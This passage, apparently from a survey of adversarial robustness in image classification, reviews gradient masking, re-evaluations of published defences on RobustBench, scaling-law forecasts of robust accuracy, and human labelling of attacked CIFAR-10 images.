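In the training experiments, as with MixedNUTS, the people who proposed a method usually measured its robust accuracy themselves. Outside checks come from researchers who attack other groups' classifiers again, and from public leaderboards that test every classifier the same way. These checks matter most for methods that seem to combine high clean accuracy with high robustness, because several such methods were no longer highly robust under a stronger attack.

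### How masked gradients mislead an attack

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) contrasts two ways a network can make such an attack fail. A truly robust network has its decision boundary farther from the image. Gradient masking leaves the boundary as close as it was, but the gradient no longer points towards it, so an attack that searches for the boundary in another way can still succeed.

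Designers often mask gradients without intending to. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the usual causes. Some networks contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes from one attempt to the next, or produce gradients too small or too large to compute with. The paper also gives two signs that gradients are not masked: multi-step attacks do more damage than single-step attacks, and gradient-based attacks do more damage than gradient-free ones. Conflict-aware training failed the first check at a large perturbation budget, where a single-step attack did far more damage than PGD, which takes many steps.

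### Results before and after

Masked gradients were once the norm in published defences. *MUTEN* (2021) reports that seven of the nine defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on them.

Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than ten percentage points lower. The drop was smaller for ordinary adversarial training. Croce and colleagues record that one WideResNet-34-20, trained with early stopping to avoid robust overfitting, fell from a reported 58% to 53.42%.

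High clean accuracy turned out to be a warning sign of weak robustness. On RobustBench, the plain method of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. Eight methods from 2019 and 2020 have higher clean accuracy, between 89% and 94%, but all eight have lower robust accuracy. Four have robust accuracy below 2%, including Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, with 93.79% clean and 0.26% robust accuracy.

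Even AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy. The table shows how much additional attacks lowered that estimate for several methods. The rows for Ensemble Everything Everywhere come from a separate re-test on 100 images, and the others come from RobustBench.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Lowest robust accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 61.8% | 10.9% |
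| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 47.9% | 13.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on RaWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps whenever a different signal enters the top group. RobustBench also cites an adaptive attack that left 0.16% robust accuracy on another network with this design, even though that network had been through adversarial training. The attack comes from a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that many defences could still be broken although their designers had tried to test them adaptively.

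Stable Neural ODE replaces part of a robust WideResNet-70-16 with a block that solves a differential equation. This seemed to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by almost five points, but attacks built on the original WideResNet and then applied to the new network removed that gain. The original has 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy, and the new network gains 1.5 clean points and loses 2.4 robust points. Lowering $\beta$ in TRADES usually gives a better trade-off.

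For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack is far more reliable. Another attack, MultiTargeted, was run on eleven of the CIFAR-10 entries and lowered their robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the leading entry from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000 (RobustBench). A one-point difference between two such networks under AutoAttack is therefore probably real, but the same difference means little if one network contains an unusual component.

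Even defences published at good venues can be poorly tested. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines SABRE, which was published at a leading computer security conference. The SABRE paper stated that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, down from 29%, but it included no adaptive attack. It also reported higher accuracy under attack than without one, which is impossible by definition. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* found that earlier tests had also significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks, a less common type whose units send brief pulses and give an attacker only approximate gradients.

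### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The largest drop in the table is for a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. They reported more than 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy close to the best known, without adversarial training. If these results had held up, the defence would have largely removed the trade-off. The network receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and makes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can decide the answer.

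The network's gradients also seemed meaningful, which was a further reason to take the defence seriously. When an attacker changed a blank image without limit until the network classified it as a cat, the image developed cat-like features, as often happens with robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and found that both CrossMax and the randomness masked the gradients. They lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6% by building the attack on a version of the defence that simply averaged the layers' predictions. They then lowered it to about 11% by averaging the gradient over many random copies, taking more steps and changing the loss.

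They also tested the original attack by retraining the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version within the budget. The attack found one only 60% of the time. This check needs no new attack, so the designers of a defence could run it before publishing. The cat-like images did not prove robustness, since an earlier defence, ME-Net, had also produced interpretable perturbations and turned out to be only weakly robust.

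The re-test also needed correcting. Its first version reported robust accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its own limit on how much it could change an image. Each round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so the change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack.

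Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper limit and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The two sides' results still differ, but both are far below the original 48% and no better than plain adversarial training, which gave a small ResNet 25.02% in the RAAT experiments. The defence compares even less well on CIFAR-10, where Hou and Liu's plain network trained at 4/255 has almost the same clean accuracy, 88.51%, and 26.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The re-test used only 100 images, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points.

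Fort's remaining objection is that an attack counted as successful may also change what people see in the image. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. The network now classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with it. Two hand-picked images are not enough to show how often this happens, but the objection applies to every robust accuracy measured at 8/255.

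### GAIRAT and training weights

GAIRAT (2021) gives images near the decision boundary more weight in training. Its RobustBench entry, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra images, has 89.36% clean and 59.64% robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture and was also trained with extra images but without GAIRAT's weights, is practically equal at 89.69% and 59.53%. GAIRAT was also tested with a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 7.9/255, which makes the attack a little easier to withstand.

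Without extra images, GAIRAT and the similar method MAIL both scored far below plain adversarial training with weight averaging in the comparison of eleven methods. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that changing the attack strength on boundary images had almost no effect on robustness. The respectable leaderboard score probably comes more from the extra images than from the weighting.

### Which kinds of method held up

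Methods that change or screen the image before classifying it have a poor record. Wang and colleagues list randomisation, input denoising and feature squeezing among the techniques that mostly failed against adaptive attacks. Feature squeezing detects attacks by simplifying the image and checking whether the prediction changes by a large amount.

Diffusion purification revives the idea of cleaning an image before classifying it. A diffusion model adds noise to the input and then removes it, hoping to remove the attacker's changes too. Huang, Chen and Lin note that this is slow and that its randomness has proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They also re-tested a classifier built on the frozen features of a diffusion model, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over the random noise. With the noise held fixed, classifiers built on such features withstood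 small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but they still needed adversarial training to be competitive at the usual perturbation size.

Zhang and colleagues name three approaches that have survived: adversarial training, certified training and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, often about 1,000, and derives a probabilistic guarantee from the votes. Randomness is therefore a fault only when the sole evidence for robustness is that a particular attack failed. However, certified methods generally have lower robust accuracy than adversarial training has under attack, or take much longer to classify an image.

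### MeanSparse

MeanSparse (2024) is a more subtle case, because it starts from networks that really are robust. Without retraining the network, it adds an operation before the activation functions to remove small variations around each feature's average value. The idea is that these variations contribute little to accuracy but attackers can exploit them. The method appeared to set new records under AutoAttack.

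When MeanSparse removes small variations, it also removes their gradient. RobustBench therefore lists a second result, from an attack that computes gradients using a smooth approximation of MeanSparse. The next table compares the lowest robust accuracy found for each network with and without MeanSparse.

| Network | Clean accuracy, without → with | Lowest robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
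| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.68% → 93.60% | 73.71% → 73.10% |
| RaWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.27% → 93.24% | 71.07% → 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 75.13% | 42.66% → 42.25% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 78.92% → 78.80% | 59.56% → 58.92% |

Both accuracies are slightly lower with MeanSparse in every row. The apparent gain of one to two points on the CIFAR datasets came from masked gradients, and nearly all the real robustness came from the original network. A MeanSparse network would still rank first on both CIFAR lists if they were sorted by the AutoAttack column alone.

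### Leading entries

The table below gives the lowest robust accuracy found for each entry, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. It leaves out the MeanSparse networks. The ImageNet figures come from the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. MIMIR, the leading ImageNet method, builds on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

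| Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training images | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million generated | About 366 million |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 300 million generated | About 79 million |
| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million generated | 267 million |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 50 million generated, plus photographs | 500 million |
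| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 50 million generated | 267 million |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 50 million generated, plus photographs | 500 million |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 with IKL | 73.85% | 39.18% | 50 million generated | 36.5 million |
| ImageNet, Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% | Not listed | About 198 million |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | Not listed | 198 million |
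| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% | Not listed | 395 million |

RobustBench's extra-data column counts additional real images but not generated ones, so the first-placed network is listed as using no extra data despite its 300 million generated images. These are mentioned only in a note under the title.

The lists also lag behind published results. Their newest entries date from 2024, and the CIFAR-10 list doesn't include the ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues, which beats the leader on both measures. The order at the top of the ImageNet list is nearly arbitrary, because the leader is ahead by only 0.12 points in robust accuracy. That is six images if the test used 5,000, the number in the maintainers' instructions.

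### Do clean and robust accuracy rise together?

Near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, models with higher robust accuracy also tend to have higher clean accuracy. The ten entries with the highest robust accuracy average 93.5% clean accuracy, while those ranked 61 to 70, with robust accuracy of 52% to 54%, average 85.9%. This pattern alone does not show that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy.

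The pattern disappears among networks trained under more similar conditions. Twenty entries use a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images. The seven most robust, all above 56% robust accuracy, average 85.9% clean accuracy. Five others, with robust accuracy between 41% and 50%, average 86.9% clean accuracy. The two with the highest clean accuracy, 91.51% and 93.79%, have the lowest robust accuracy, 34.22% and 0.26%.

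Clean and robust accuracy can rise together across leaderboard entries and still trade off within each one, because better data improves the achievable combinations of the two. A million generated images raised both accuracies of Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, so the two accuracies would appear to rise together on a leaderboard that listed the networks trained with and without those images. Yet with the same million images, lowering $\beta$ still raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. The top entries have more data, larger networks and longer training than those in the middle, and each could probably still gain some of one accuracy by giving up some of the other.

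Pairs of entries that differ mainly in their data show the same shift. Gowal and colleagues submitted two WideResNet-70-16 networks for CIFAR-100. The one trained with extra images has 69.15% clean accuracy, compared with 60.86% for the other, and 36.88% robust accuracy, compared with 30.03% (RobustBench).

Comparing entries with the same network and the same number of extra images shows roughly how much a change of method helps, although the entries may differ in training length and other settings. Three CIFAR-10 entries use a WideResNet-28-10 and a million generated images. One, which relies on stronger image augmentation, has 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. HAT has 88.16% and 60.97%, and SCORE has 88.61% and 61.04%. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, however, SCORE has 0.5 points higher clean accuracy than the augmentation method but 0.9 points lower robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100,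 IKL has 1.3 points higher clean accuracy and 0.4 points higher robust accuracy than the usual TRADES recipe with the same network and 50 million generated images. These gains are useful but much smaller than the effect of better images.

DAJAT is the best evidence for a larger gain from the training method alone. Without extra images, its WideResNet-34-10 reaches 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy, which is 1.6 and 13.8 points higher than the original method of Mądry and colleagues achieves with the same architecture. Training settings improved in the years between the two methods, so DAJAT's augmentations don't account for all of that gain.

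### Defences and attacks outside the ranking

The re-tests of randomised defences support Croce and colleagues' decision to exclude defences that use randomness or optimisation while classifying, but the ranking therefore omits some serious alternatives, such as diffusion classifiers. These add noise to an image, denoise it once for each class and choose the class whose result is closest to the original. Huang, Chen and Lin describe evidence that diffusion classifiers are robust and make errors similar to people's, but a full test on ImageNet is impractical because the classifiers are so slow.

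The main ranking also covers one type of attack at one budget. On the separate list for attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change to 0.5, a robust WideResNet-28-10 has 83.68% robust accuracy and higher clean accuracy than the listed standard network of the same architecture (95.16% against 94.78%). The comparison is not matched, because the robust network was trained using the recipe with generated images. The budget is also comparatively small, since changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean size 1.74.

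A classifier that is robust to attacks is not always robust to ordinary image damage such as blur or bad weather. Croce and colleagues give an example in which a standard network labels 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks label only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. They add that adversarial training helps on average across all the types of damage in that test. The best network on the list for damaged images has 96.56% clean accuracy, higher than the standard network's, so robustness to such damage need not reduce clean accuracy.

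Gains at 8/255 do not always extend to attacks not used in training. The RaWRN redesign and the IKL loss, for example, both lowered accuracy under the Euclidean attack. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), however, modified two ImageNet architectures, partly by adding a convolutional stem, which improved robustness to two unfamiliar types of attack even more than to the type used in training. Their transformer generalised best to the unfamiliar attacks, although their ConvNeXt was more robust to the familiar one. Diffusion representation alignment also improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks, as did adaptive smoothing in the OODRobustBench test.

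## Scaling-law forecasts and human labelling of attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the network that leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, also forecast how much robust accuracy could rise with more training images and larger networks. Their forecast levels off near 90%. To find out why, they labelled the attacked images that their best network got wrong, and concluded that many of these images no longer show their original class.

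### A formula for the loss

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came in seven sets of different quality, measured by FID (lower is better). Each network saw almost every image only once, so the results show what a new image is worth. With the fitted constants filled in, their main formula is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

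where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID. $L$ is the TRADES loss on the test images, with $\beta = 5$.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. A tenfold increase in either cuts the corresponding term by about 40%. The third term is a floor that only better images can lower. Poor images also reduce the benefit of adding more of them.

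A straight line then converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For a network with 366 million parameters trained on 500 million images of the best quality (FID 1.65), the three terms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. They add up to a loss of 0.70, which gives an accuracy of about 74%. The floor of 0.56 is four fifths of that loss, so adding parameters and images alone could remove only the remaining fifth.

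The formula fits well within the range of the experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues set the size terms using 40 runs on the best image set and the quality terms using three other sets. The fitted formula then accurately predicted the loss on two further sets. They left out small networks trained on very large sets, which did worse than the formula predicts, but including them barely changes the constants.

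### Choosing the network size

Training takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, a larger network must be trained on fewer images. The best choice is the combination of network size and number of images that minimises the loss. Since the exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are almost equal, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, each should be roughly ten times larger.

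By this formula, the previous best network was too large for the compute used to train it. It had 267 million parameters, while the best size was roughly 90 million, and it trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network of 79 million parameters on more than three times as many images.

| Network | Parameters | Relative training compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
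|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, previous best | 267 million | 1 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 1 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | About 7 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The smaller network gains 0.9 points of robust accuracy, loses 0.14 points of clean accuracy and needs less than a third of the computation per image. The two new networks also used images from newer generators, so size is not the only difference. The largest network trained on 500 million images drawn from a pool of 300 million, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Another network, trained only on generated images, still reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

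The largest run also tests how well the formula extrapolates, since it used about six times as much compute as any run used to fit it. The formula predicted 74%, which is within about a point of the result after allowing for AutoAttack usually giving slightly lower figures than PGD.

### The forecast of 90%

With unlimited compute and perfect images (FID 0), the formula reaches its floor of 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. Under the formula, that much compute would train a network of about three trillion parameters on 45 trillion perfect images, and the network would reach only 89%.

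These figures depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Bartoldson and colleagues tried two other methods. One extends the line through the lowest losses at each level of compute, and the other adds a term for how much poor image quality limits the benefit of more data. The table uses the same straight line to convert all three forecasts into robust accuracy. "Current images" have an FID of 1.76.

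| Method | Current images, $10^{25}$ operations | Current images, unlimited compute | Perfect images, unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of best losses | 88% | No limit in the model | Not modelled |
| Main formula | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| Formula with a data-quality limit | 79% | 79% | 87% |

At $10^{25}$ operations, about 7,000 times the compute of the largest network, the methods differ by almost ten points. The runs behind the fit span about three orders of magnitude in compute, and the $10^{30}$ estimate lies nearly ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest of them. The line that converts loss to accuracy is also uncertain, because it gives 126% accuracy at zero loss. It must bend somewhere, and nobody knows whether it bends before 90%. The forecast is good evidence that the current recipe improves slowly, but weak evidence for a ceiling at any particular figure.

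### Other scaling studies

An earlier forecast shows how quickly such estimates can go out of date. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the loss, activation function, number of attack steps, training length and use of a million generated images. They took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and fitted

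$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute raises accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Their best network reached 60.14%. By the counting rule above, WideResNet-94-16 used about 34 times as much compute as their largest run. Their curve would have predicted about 62% for it, but it reached 73.71%.

The curve failed because later networks were trained on far more and better images than the million from an older generator. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that accuracy rose faster with compute when training included generated images, and they recommended more research on extra data. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula accounts for image quality and quantity, but it assumes a WideResNet and the TRADES loss. The ViT-L/2 transformer has since beaten WideResNet-94-16 on both clean and robust accuracy with the same number of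 training images.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published WideResNet-70-16 and got 59.92% robust accuracy instead of 63.58%, despite carefully checking their code and settings. On their scaling curve, a gap of that size corresponds to several hundred times the compute. Small differences in set-up can therefore be larger than the effect a scaling study is meant to measure.

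On ImageNet, scale has brought much larger gains. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned web images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. To reduce the compute needed, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images in the first stage cut its compute by three quarters but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.5% to 52.5%.

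That smaller transformer still had the trade-off. A one-step attack in the final stage gave 75.0% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy, while a three-step attack gave 73.0% and 52.5%. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, later reached 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet by scaling up the generated data and the networks, though they had to counter oscillations in the loss that led to overfitting. Neither result suggests a plateau like the one forecast for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet's smaller perturbation budget makes the two datasets hard to compare.

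*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that test images benefit most from generated training images when they closely resemble one of them. Training on only the most similar 1% of generated images could give about the same robustness as training on the full set. Part of the benefit of a larger $D$ may therefore come from including images close to particular test images, in which case scores on newly collected photographs would be lower. A new test set would settle this for both clean and robust accuracy.

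Forecasts would be more convincing if researchers published them before running the largest experiments. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a preregistered study on language classifiers. A curve fitted without the largest model predicted, within its margin of error, how much compute that model would need to resist an attack.

### People labelling attacked images

WideResNet-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can read images, did the same. The three people then labelled the clean versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones on average, and at least 21% lower for each person.

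On average, the human labellers got about 64% of the attacked images right. Assuming they would also have got the other 7,371 test images right, their accuracy over the whole set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked images right, so its accuracy would be 85.31% on the same assumption.

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, so Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid, meaning that it still showed its labelled class, only if at least two of the four labellers got it right or one got it right with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked image of a horse looks like a dog. The other 61% showed no clear object.

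Part of the measured robust error is due to the benchmark, which includes invalid images. AutoAttack assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class, so the only correct answer for the dog-like horse is "horse". A network that labelled this image as people do would be marked wrong. Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the network classifies 7,371 correctly, so its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

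Most of the network's robust error remains after this correction. The network classifies 9,368 clean images correctly but misclassifies 1,997 of them under attack. Even if every invalid image were among those 1,997, at least 1,270 would still show the right class, so invalid images explain at most a little more than a third of the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

### How far to trust the human figures

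Three labellers from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and they labelled only 32 by 32 pixel images from a single dataset. The share of test images counted as invalid, meaning that people cannot label them, also depends on the rule. It is 7% under the published rule and would be near 10% if the rule counted the average person's mistakes instead.

The 90.46% differs from human robust accuracy in the usual sense because the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool a particular person would presumably lower their accuracy more. The estimate also assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images they did not label. Its close match with the 89.8% ceiling is therefore partly luck, especially as another of the fitted formulas gives a ceiling of 87%.

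Other experiments do support the basic finding that small changes to an image can mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found the same effect with high-resolution ImageNet pictures and found that people are fooled more easily when the attack targets a robust network. Fort's two lecture images, the house and the sea, also support the finding.

This also weakens the argument that the trade-off is avoidable because the classes are separated. Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in the dataset. An attacker creates new images, and some within 8/255 of a horse image look like a dog. For a minority of images, the classes therefore seem to meet within the perturbation budget, as the proofs of an unavoidable trade-off assume.

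Removing invalid images from the benchmark avoids penalising a network for changing its answer when the image really has changed, but doesn't penalise a network for failing to change its answer when it should have. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested for this second error. The researchers altered handwritten digits from MNIST, within a fixed limit, to make people read them as a different digit. At a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, an automated method changed the digit people saw in 37% of cases, and changes made by hand did so in 88%.

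They then tried these digits on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy at that limit. It agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and only 12% of the handmade ones, because it kept giving the original answer. The limit is about 13 times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the problem is probably much smaller there. Still, a classifier can get a high robustness score by ignoring changes that alter which digit people see.

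Testers could instead use changes that have been tested on people and leave most images recognisable. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid geometric patterns over photographs, and six people still labelled more than 93% of them correctly at every pattern strength. Across 36 vision models and several kinds of visible change, ten times more training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attack's success rate, and a tenfold larger model with a 13.4-point drop. These results cannot replace AutoAttack scores because the changes have no fixed limit per colour value, but using such changes avoids most of the dispute about labels.

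### Robust networks and human judgement

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested on ImageNet whether robust networks classify images much as people do, as the deceptive images might suggest. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 participants which of the two classes each picture showed.

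The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. Their average is not very informative, because it had to be 50%: whenever one classifier in a pair was right, the other had to be wrong. A fairer test used 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

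Neither clean nor robust accuracy predicted which of the 17 classifiers agreed best with people, so a higher leaderboard score does not guarantee more human-like judgement on unusual images. This does not contradict the CIFAR-10 study, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs.

### What the forecast implies for clean accuracy

The formula forecasts the TRADES loss, which combines a clean term with a stability term, so it does not forecast clean accuracy. With $\beta = 5$, a network with a clean term of 0.30 and a divergence of 0.08 has a loss of 0.70, and so does a network with a clean term of 0.20 and a divergence of 0.10. The first would probably be more stable and the second more accurate on clean images, but the formula cannot distinguish them. A different $\beta$ would also change the formula's constants and perhaps the best network size.

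A 90% ceiling on robust accuracy does not limit clean accuracy, which is already above 93% in these networks. Removing invalid images does not change clean accuracy either, which is measured on unaltered images.

The trained networks are a better guide to how scaling affects clean accuracy. Using about seven times the compute, along with newer images, raised clean accuracy by 0.43 points and robust accuracy by 3.02 points. At that rate, closing the remaining gap to standard classifiers by scaling this recipe would take a lot of compute. In other experiments, lowering $\beta$ or adding diffusion representation alignment raised clean accuracy more, with far less compute.

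Invalid images could still affect clean accuracy if they occur during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. Adversarial training would then train the network to label a dog-like picture as a horse, which could push its decision boundary into the wrong place for real dogs. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training. Wang and colleagues found that weaker attacks on boundary images can improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, which fits this idea but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would train two otherwise identical networks, one with the invalid images and one without, and compare their clean and robust accuracy.
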